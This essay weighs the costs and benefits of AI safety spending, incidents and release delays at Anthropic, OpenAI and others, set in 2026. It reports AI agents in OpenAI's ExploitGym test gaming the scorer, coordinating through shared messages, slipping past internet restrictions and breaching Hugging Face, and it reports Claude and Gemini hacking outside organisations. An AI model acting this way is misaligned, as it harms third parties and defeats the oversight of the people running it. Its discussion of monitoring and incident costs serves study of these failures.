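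Lack of cash is a weaker excuse. Anthropic wrote in the September draft that it had to divide limited funds between compute, talent and safety. Its cash and short-term investments rose from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express, to $131.7 billion at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. Doubling its safety compute for half a year would have used about 0.3 per cent of the June total. It would also have increased the half-year operating loss of $693 million by about half, which shareholders would notice more than the reduction in cash.

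Enforcing its own rules may cost Anthropic more than its safety research does. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue, or three to four times what Anthropic spent on safety compute in the same period. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them.

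Only part of this is a cost of safety. Someone who resells access without permission breaks the commercial terms but may not endanger anyone, and even strict enforcement takes time to catch violators. Still, the figure shows why the share devoted to safety research is an incomplete measure of commitment. A developer could raise that share from 6 to 10 per cent and do less for public safety than it would by suspending dangerous customers a month sooner.

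### Money from outside

Governments and charities have no product to release, and they can pay for safety work that earns a developer nothing. But their budgets are small by industry standards. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Anthropic spends that much on R&D compute in about eleven hours, and on safety compute in about eight days. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI would cover six weeks of Anthropic's safety compute.

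The column in DT Next put worldwide spending on reducing AI's existential risk at a little over $100 million in 2024. I estimate Anthropic's spending on safety compute alone at seven times that. Spending has surely grown since 2024, but the two figures probably also count different things. Anthropic counts a filter that stops Claude from giving bad medical advice as safety work, but someone adding up efforts to prevent extinction would leave it out.

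Money for safety testing may buy more per dollar when it is spent on independent evaluators, because they don't share the developer's incentive to believe that a model is ready. But they depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and more funding won't help an evaluator who gets only a few days with one.

Anthropic's listing could greatly increase charitable funding. The company has created a class of shares that gives employees votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, thezvi explains. At the valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion that Yeni Şafak reported before the listing, every 1 per cent of the company that employees give away is worth $15 billion, more than a hundred times the 2024 estimate of worldwide spending on AI safety. Much of it may go to other causes. Whatever reaches AI safety will come from Anthropic's commercial success, and organisations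 that depend on donated shares will lose money if the company slows down, which gives them a financial reason not to recommend a delay.

### Against 1 per cent of GDP

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. If ten developers, a high estimate of the number at the frontier, each spent as much on safety compute as Anthropic seems to, the total would be about $7 billion. Doubling that to allow for salaries gives $14 billion, or 0.05 per cent of GDP. The outside budgets are too small to change the result.

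The gap of more than twentyfold depends on a benchmark from Jones's uncorrected formula. His rough estimate of about $34 billion a year for the United States holds up better, and $14 billion falls short of it by a little more than half. That estimate also depends on a guess about how well the money works. I think the accounts are good evidence that developers spend little on safety compared with capability, but poor evidence of how much more would be worth spending.

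The AI industry can absorb very large sums. Anthropic's deals for chips, data centres and other capacity could cost it as much as $807 billion over ten years, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. Spread evenly, that is about a quarter of 1 per cent of US GDP each year for one company. Safety research would have more trouble absorbing such sums because it needs people with the right skills. At the $350,000 a year that IFP allows for a technical employee, $310 billion (about 1 per cent of US GDP) would pay for almost 900,000 employees, while Anthropic has about 5,300 in total.

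## Losses from AI failures so far, and who paid them

The largest payment for harm in Anthropic's accounts went to authors who accused the company of training its models on pirated books. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that Anthropic paid $300 million of the $1.5 billion settlement in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion in June 2026. Known payments for safety failures are far smaller. Many of those failures have no published cost, often because someone other than the developer bore the losses.

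### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the limits of its models' hacking ability. In its August technical report, OpenAI blames impossible tasks, agents trained to be persistent, and messages that agents left for each other in a shared software store.

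OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

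Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, so they didn't need to attack Hugging Face to cheat. But they assumed that the scoring program would check how they got the answers, and they tried to evade that check, which OpenAI had apparently never built. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known route and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet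 by another route the next day. On 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrative access to several groups of machines.

Stopping the run on 27 June would have cost little. OpenAI did stop its hacking tests for about two days in July, after the outage. Clearer instructions would have cost even less. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its coding product cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level. Removing the unsolved tasks would also have helped, but OpenAI would have lost any that a better model could solve.

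OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which AI systems read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim, and the alarm on 27 June hadn't stopped the run. The new rules matter more, because OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Suppose a pause costs $200,000 and a breach costs $15 million. Pausing is worthwhile if at least 1 in 75 of these alarms would otherwise lead to a breach.

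### What the breach cost

OpenAI used 3 million chip-hours to investigate. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three experts valued that compute at $4 million to $15 million. However, OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. METR used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its own investigation.

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists while its staff worked around the clock. It has not given a figure for the cost. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes a problem caused by other developers' safeguards. The company tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run a freely downloadable model on its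 own machines instead.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute to build better defences. TechSpot reports that he did not plan to sue. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request by late July. The request is at least six times the estimated cost of OpenAI's investigation, but it doesn't measure Hugging Face's loss.

On these figures, monitoring seems worth its cost for dangerous tests but not for everything a developer runs. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to the compute bill, as The Next Web reported for OpenAI, the 3 million chip-hours spent on the investigation would have been enough to monitor 15 million chip-hours of work, or about six days on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Monitoring the same cluster for a year would take nearly 60 times as many chip-hours as the investigation. To justify that, a developer would have to expect many such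 breaches or a much worse one.

The bill was also small compared with the cost of delay. By the earlier estimate, a month's delay would cost Anthropic about $0.65 billion, or more than $20 million a day. If OpenAI would lose a similar amount, even the $15 million estimate of the bill is less than the cost of one day's delay. The pauses in training that followed the breach probably cost OpenAI more than the investigation did.

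### Breaches by other developers' models

The breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 runs of its own tests, and it found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, that the breaches dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems.

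The missing precaution was an automatic check, before each run, that the test machine could not reach the internet. If an engineer spent a month building one, it would cost about $29,000 at IFP's figure of $350,000 a year. It would catch a mistake in the settings, but not an agent that finds a new way out, as OpenAI's did.

Reading a sample of runs afterwards would have been a poor substitute. If each of the three victims was affected by a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2 per cent chance of including any of those runs. Anthropic declined to identify the organisations, so outsiders can't estimate their losses or find out whether it compensated them.

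Other developers had similar failures. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Meta's Muse hacked another company after an outside tester, Irregular, mistakenly left it with internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at major AI companies, though some harmed no outsider.

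A victim can't claim compensation from a developer without knowing that its model was responsible. If only one breach in four were discovered, a developer that paid for all the damage in the discovered cases would still pay, on average, only a quarter of the total. Courts would have to award four times the damage in each of those cases to give the developer the right incentive.

### A death and a lawsuit

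In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month after the lawsuit.

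According to the parents, OpenAI had already paid for detection but lacked an adequate response, such as ending the conversation or bringing in a person. If a trained reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each flagged conversation, each review costs $10. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the reviews would be worth their cost if one in a million prevented a death. This estimate leaves out the loss of privacy and the harm that a clumsy intervention could do, but it suggests that a response could be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeded.

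No payment can reverse his family's loss. When a developer does pay, the sum may remain secret. The chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, but did not disclose the terms.

Much of the contrast with the $1.5 billion book settlement comes from how the law treats the two kinds of claim. American copyright law allows a fixed range of damages for each work, so potential damages rise predictably with the number of books. Parents who sue over a death have to prove that the chatbot helped to cause it. The sums developers have paid are therefore a poor measure of how much harm their products have done.

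### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

In an older case, Cruise, a robotaxi developer owned mainly by General Motors (GM), lost much more from an accident than it paid the victim. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision, and the car began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet.

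A rule that kept the car still after it hit a person would have prevented the dragging. Cruise updated the software in all 950 of its cars about five weeks later, so the fix was probably cheap. Any such rule needs testing, though, because a car that stops in traffic can also cause accidents. Cruise made matters worse by failing to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October.

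| Payment by Cruise | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian, as reported by Fortune | $8–12 million |
| Fine from the federal road safety regulator | $1.5 million |
| Criminal fine for submitting a false report | $0.5 million |
| Fine from California's utilities regulator | $0.1 million |
| Total | $10–14 million |

GM lost about $3.5 billion on Cruise in 2023, so these payments were little more than one day's losses. The commercial damage was far greater. Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after investing more than $10 billion.

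The accident doesn't explain all of that. GM had spent most of the money before the accident, and it said it stopped because of the cost of expansion and growing competition. But if the accident and its aftermath destroyed even $1 billion of future value, that loss was at least 70 times what Cruise and its owners lost through fines and compensation.

The software error became a crisis for the whole company mainly because the company lost its permits. OpenAI didn't need a permit to run ExploitGym, so regulators had none to revoke after the breach of Hugging Face.

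### What share prices can reveal

Share prices can show losses that fines and settlements miss, such as damage to customers' trust. In an event study, researchers compare a company's return around an announcement with the return they would expect given the rest of the market, then average the difference over many announcements. This method is poorly suited to the biggest incidents of 2026 because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had listed shares in July, and Anthropic listed only in November, when investors already knew about its models' breaches.

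Ordinary security breaches offer a rough comparison. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) studied 66 internet security breaches in which companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days. The same percentage of Anthropic's $1.1 trillion value would be $23 billion, or 23 times the cost of the imaginary $1 billion safety programme. But the companies in that study were victims of attacks around the turn of the century, and investors may react differently to a developer whose model attacks someone else.

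Single cases are hard to interpret. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value on 8 February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. The error harmed nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. If so, the loss gave Google an incentive to move faster rather than take more time over safety.

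A convincing study would need many incidents. If a company's shares normally move by σ per cent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average fall of d per cent is about

(2.8 × σ / d)²

With σ at 1.5 and d at 0.5, detecting the effect would take about 70 incidents. An effect of half a per cent is easy to miss, but it would amount to $5.5 billion for a company worth $1.1 trillion.

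Failures by AI agents could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers, according to an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. A fall in the share price would not show which of these risks investors were reacting to.

 

### How the law moves losses back to the developer

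Hugging Face bears its own losses unless OpenAI volunteers to pay or a court orders it to. The main federal hacking law is a poor fit because it requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that a negligence claim may suit the case better, since OpenAI chose to switch off its filters and run the models in an environment that failed to contain them. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) also expects responsibility to remain with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems. In California, a company can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own.

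The first known lawsuit over the breach wouldn't compensate Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September for an order forbidding unauthorised access to other people's computers. The suit seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST says it has the right to sue because it diverted staff time and money to deal with the breach. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

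*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes a court order would lead the whole industry to change how it develops AI. The order could do that without shifting any past loss to someone else, because companies can be penalized just for breaking it.

Damages stop working as an incentive once they exceed what a company owns. Insurance could make more money available to victims, and insurers could reward precautions before any accident by charging careful developers less. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. Insurers particularly fear a single mistake that harms many customers at once, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. Verisk, which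 writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money or creating its own insurance company. Either would help pay ordinary claims, but neither would give an outsider a reason to check the company's safety work or add much to what victims of a huge disaster could recover.

Fines can apply before anyone suffers harm. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $81 billion, Anthropic's annualised rate in October 2026, could be fined up to about $2.4 billion.

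An audit law such as Illinois's makes neglect easier to discover. METR's investigation shows roughly what outside scrutiny costs. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings four weeks after they began. If all three worked full-time for those four weeks at IFP's figure of $350,000 a year, their time cost about $80,000, and model access brought the total to roughly $480,000. One such inquiry a month would cost less than $6 million a year.

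Heavy penalties could make developers less willing to let investigators in. METR acknowledges that it considered this danger when negotiating the wording of its report with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information. A legally required audit doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill in the same way.

### How much each rule changes the firm's answer

The imaginary safety programme costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of a $10 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points, so it is worth $10 billion to society. The table shows what it is worth to two developers under different rules. It assumes that each developer has the same ratio of turnover to value as Anthropic, and that the fine is for skipping the programme, whether or not a disaster follows.

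| Rule | Developer worth $100 billion | Developer worth $1.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Certain liability, up to all it owns | $0.10 billion | $1.10 billion |
| Liability, but victims can prove their case only half the time | $0.05 billion | $0.55 billion |
| Certain liability, plus $20 billion of insurance priced according to risk | $0.12 billion | $1.12 billion |
| Certain liability, plus a 50% chance of a 3% fine | $0.21 billion | $2.3 billion |
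| The same, if audits raise the chance of a fine to 90% | $0.30 billion | $3.3 billion |

The smaller developer refuses the programme in every row. The larger one accepts it unless victims struggle to prove their case. Insurance makes little difference because $20 billion, Trout's rough limit for commercial cover, is only 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. The fine matters more because the developer would pay it while still in business, but it works only if the law requires the programme or something like it.

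The threat of losing permission to operate, which Cruise faced, is much stronger. If a ban would destroy the smaller developer's entire $100 billion value, and skipping the programme carries even a 0.9 per cent chance of causing one, the programme is worth buying. A regulator with that power could also do great damage by requiring a programme that doesn't work, since the developer would pay for it whether or not it worked.

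### From small losses to a very large one

The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can harm outsiders without anyone intending it, and that some inexpensive precautions were missing. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a $10 trillion loss. No such loss occurred in the first four years after ChatGPT's release, but at 95 per cent confidence that is consistent with any annual risk up to 53 per cent.

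Extrapolating from smaller losses doesn't give a reliable estimate of how likely a $10 trillion loss is. If a serious incident costs $15 million, the top estimate for OpenAI's investigation, a $10 trillion loss is about 670,000 times as large. About 1 serious incident in 670,000 would be that bad if incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, but about 1 in 820 would be if they become only about three times rarer. The incidents so far are too few, and most lack a published cost, to establish which rate is closer to the truth.

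Whether the programme is worth its cost depends on which pattern holds. If it prevented one serious incident, the benefit would be about $15 million under the first pattern and $12 billion under the second, counting only the chance that the incident would have become a $10 trillion disaster.

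## Decisions by developers under pressure to release

AI developers have made too few well-documented choices between safety and a release date for anyone to analyse them statistically. Drug regulators and airlines have faced similar pressures for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which promises quick decisions in return. In 2008 the Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues asked whether drugs that the agency approved just before its deadlines proved more dangerous than others. They looked for drugs that later left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

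They first reported such problems with 14 per cent of the deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the rest. The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15 per cent of 88 deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others.

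The gap remained after the correction, but it depends on few cases. Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, and omitting a handful of warnings had raised the ratio from three to nearly five. A simple 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 18 percentage points.

The deadline may not be the cause of later safety problems, either. A drug that raises difficult questions is more likely to cause problems later, however carefully the FDA works, and it also takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, confirmed that decisions cluster before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that this follow-up left out obvious factors that could explain the link between deadlines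 and safety, and that its data contained clear errors.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) offers better evidence because it studies dates unrelated to any particular drug. American regulators grant 15 per cent of their approvals in December, when an even spread would give about 8 per cent. Approvals also jump in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Drugs approved just before such dates later have more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths, even when the study adjusts for disease and year. The pattern is worse in Decembers that follow a slow year, when regulators have more catching up to do.

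Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed drug reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate is rough, partly because doctors and patients report adverse effects unevenly. They acknowledge that rushing could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious, since some people get a useful drug sooner. The same could be true of a quick AI release.

If the end of the year makes FDA reviewers less careful, even though they don't sell the drugs they approve, a developer's own testers are probably at greater risk of carelessness, because their employer loses revenue while they test. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators review some drugs again if they approved them in a busy period. A developer could do the same with a model it finished testing in the days before a launch.

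### Airlines with thin profits

A developer may also cut corners because it is short of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American airlines, which had nearly 1,000 accidents between 1957 and 1986. She asked whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accident rate in the next. Her model sets the expected number of accidents at

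departures × exp(β × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include flight length, the airline's experience and the general improvement in safety over time. She estimated β at −0.97, so a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) goes with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

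The estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.54) and doesn't quite rule out zero effect on its own. But when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the effect was larger and clearer. That counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both profit and safety.

The link was strongest for small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with 14 to 19 per cent fewer accidents. She found no clear effect for the largest airlines. She suggests that they may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely.

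A later paper by Stamolampros, *Economic pressures on airlines’ safety performance*, also finds that safety varies with economic conditions such as fuel prices and stock-market volatility. But a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, found that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its goal. Each 10 per cent deviation from the goal, in either direction, went with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident.

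Frontier developers aren't short of money in the way Rose's small airlines were. Narrowly missing a target is a more plausible danger for them, because a developer slightly behind a rival can hope to catch up by releasing a few weeks sooner. The reassuring result for large airlines may not apply to AI developers, who have no equivalent of the federal safety inspectors those airlines had.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

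Press reports suggest that OpenAI has shortened its testing to meet launch dates. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week before the launch that May. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some staff and outside groups were getting days to test new models, down from months in the past. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, and in 2025 it said automation had made its tests more efficient.

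Safety testing can become faster without becoming worse. Running standard questions has become quicker, and a computer can get through thousands overnight. But people still need time to find faults that nobody has thought to test for, and this is the work developers are most likely to cut when the schedule is short.

In April 2025, OpenAI also added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The clause lets the company adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

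The case for this clause is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If anyone can already get help with an attack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same help. The case is much weaker when the danger is a model that acts against its instructions, because a second such model adds its own risk whatever the first one does.

Anthropic had made a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest example of competition changing a developer's safety rules, because the size of Anthropic's lead does not affect how dangerous its model is.

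The change makes sense for the company, since slowing down alone did little good in the two-developer race. But a pledge that applies only to a developer with a comfortable lead will seldom apply when the pressure to deploy is strongest.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work on its models several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

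News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Of these decisions, this is the strongest evidence of restraint under pressure to release, because OpenAI had a model to sell and gave up its planned October release date.

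All of these decisions followed embarrassing failures, though. A company whose agents have just attacked outsiders has commercial reasons to wait, since another breach could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. GPT-6.1 Astra also had the same kind of fault that had caused the scandal. OpenAI's response shows it can put safety before a launch when the danger is recent and public, but a less familiar fault might not have stopped the release.

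### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. He wanted tighter security and better alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

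Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, and is transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). At $350,000 a year each, 100 employees cost $35 million a year, or about five hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company loses more by giving up the work they would otherwise have done on its next product.

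Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. But the delay looks small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks in a year, Anthropic would still be improving them about 1.8 times as fast as before.

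*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knows when it had planned to start and only the company decides when the safety work is good enough. The post still accepts that the delay is real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

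He also notes that the company released its products on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The postponed model had not begun training and would have earned nothing for some time, so delaying it is a weaker test of deployment pressure than withholding a finished model. By Amodei's account, Anthropic has also withheld a finished model, holding Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably giving up much of a lead of several months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

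Another new rule gives a rough idea of how much competition limits restraint. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on more capable successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on every frontier developer. Anthropic has therefore accepted a sixth to a quarter of the wait he thinks the industry needs. The company calls its version a trial, so caution about an untested rule may explain part of the gap, but a developer that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead.

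A company can also deliver less than it promised. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the developers have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Some of the pressure on Anthropic favours caution. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. If rivals copy the practice to attract the same people, competition for recruits spreads restraint. This works best for practices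 that recruits can see and compare.

### Opus 5.5

Amodei's first essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face could have been far worse with more capable agents. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he warned that misaligned agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. He wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

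Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release didn't contradict Amodei's proposal, although it looks hypocritical. He used "pacing" to mean that developers should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He said explicitly that this didn't require them to stop training models or making technical progress. He also expected much of the slowdown to come from coordination between companies, and no agreement to coordinate existed by 22 September.

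That defence has a weakness, because if pacing allows any release that the developer considers safe enough, it allows nearly everything developers were already doing. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to release Opus 5.5 quickly, since its models had compared poorly with rivals' that quarter. Amodei's concern about the industry's speed did not lead his company to hold back a competitive product that month, though no one can tell from the release date alone whether it cut any tests short.

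### What a delay costs shareholders

An invented example shows when a delay like Anthropic's would be in its shareholders' interest. Suppose the delay costs 10 per cent of one quarter's revenue. With revenue of $16.8 billion, that is $1.68 billion. Suppose also that the company is worth $1.3 trillion and that a serious failure would destroy all of it. The delay pays if it lowers the probability of that failure by at least

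$1.68 billion / $1,300 billion ≈ 0.13 percentage points

or about 1 in 770. The 10 per cent is an assumption, though the growth figures from Anthropic's third quarter would give a similar loss of about $1.4 billion for six weeks.

Six weeks of work on security and alignment could conceivably have an effect of 1 in 770. But the example assumes that customers come back. If some leave for good, the company loses part of its value as well as the quarter's revenue.

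| Lasting loss of company value | Total cost of the delay | Fall in the chance of failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.7 billion | 0.13 points |
| 1% | $14.7 billion | 1.1 points |
| 5% | $66.7 billion | 5.1 points |
| 10% | $131.7 billion | 10.1 points |

Lost market position quickly comes to matter far more than lost revenue. For each 1 per cent of lasting damage, the six weeks must reduce risk by another percentage point, which is a lot to expect. Rivals also may not wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

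Shareholders therefore have good reason to support a delay if competitors delay too, and to resist it if their company would delay alone. Society loses much less than shareholders do when customers switch to a competitor, but if that competitor is less careful, the delay may reduce risk by less than Anthropic hoped.

### How investors reacted

AI shares fell after Amodei's September essay, which suggests that investors expected slower progress to cost the industry money. But ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day he announced the delay. Investors may have decided that safety pays, but the rise alone does not prove it.

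The rise was much too large for that explanation. If Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after the rise, it had gained about $178 billion in a day. The delay alone would be worth that much only if it lowered the chance of losing the whole company by about 14 percentage points. Few investors can have believed that a six-week delay would do so, especially as the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

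The index provider MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, according to Tech Trenches, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7 per cent at the open, so more than half of the day's gain came later. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, but the company hadn't confirmed them.

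Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, and that Claude had made this faster. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, and links the fall to this passage. Investors who sold those shares may have bought Anthropic because its product seemed more powerful, without considering its safety.

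Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, too few to show how much their price normally moves. The fall in September is also hard to interpret. One day's prices aren't enough to separate the effect of an essay from that of everything else investors learned, and the price changes on these two days seem to support opposite conclusions.

### Does restraint protect incumbents?

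In his November essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's own steps and calls for a law. He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before new models help build their successors, and power for officials to block models with inadequate safeguards. Critics say such rules would protect the leading companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that frontier developers with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out.

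The September essay drew similar charges. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists the view that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, and quotes China's Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. President Trump rejected a slowdown for a different reason, saying that whoever wins AI wins.

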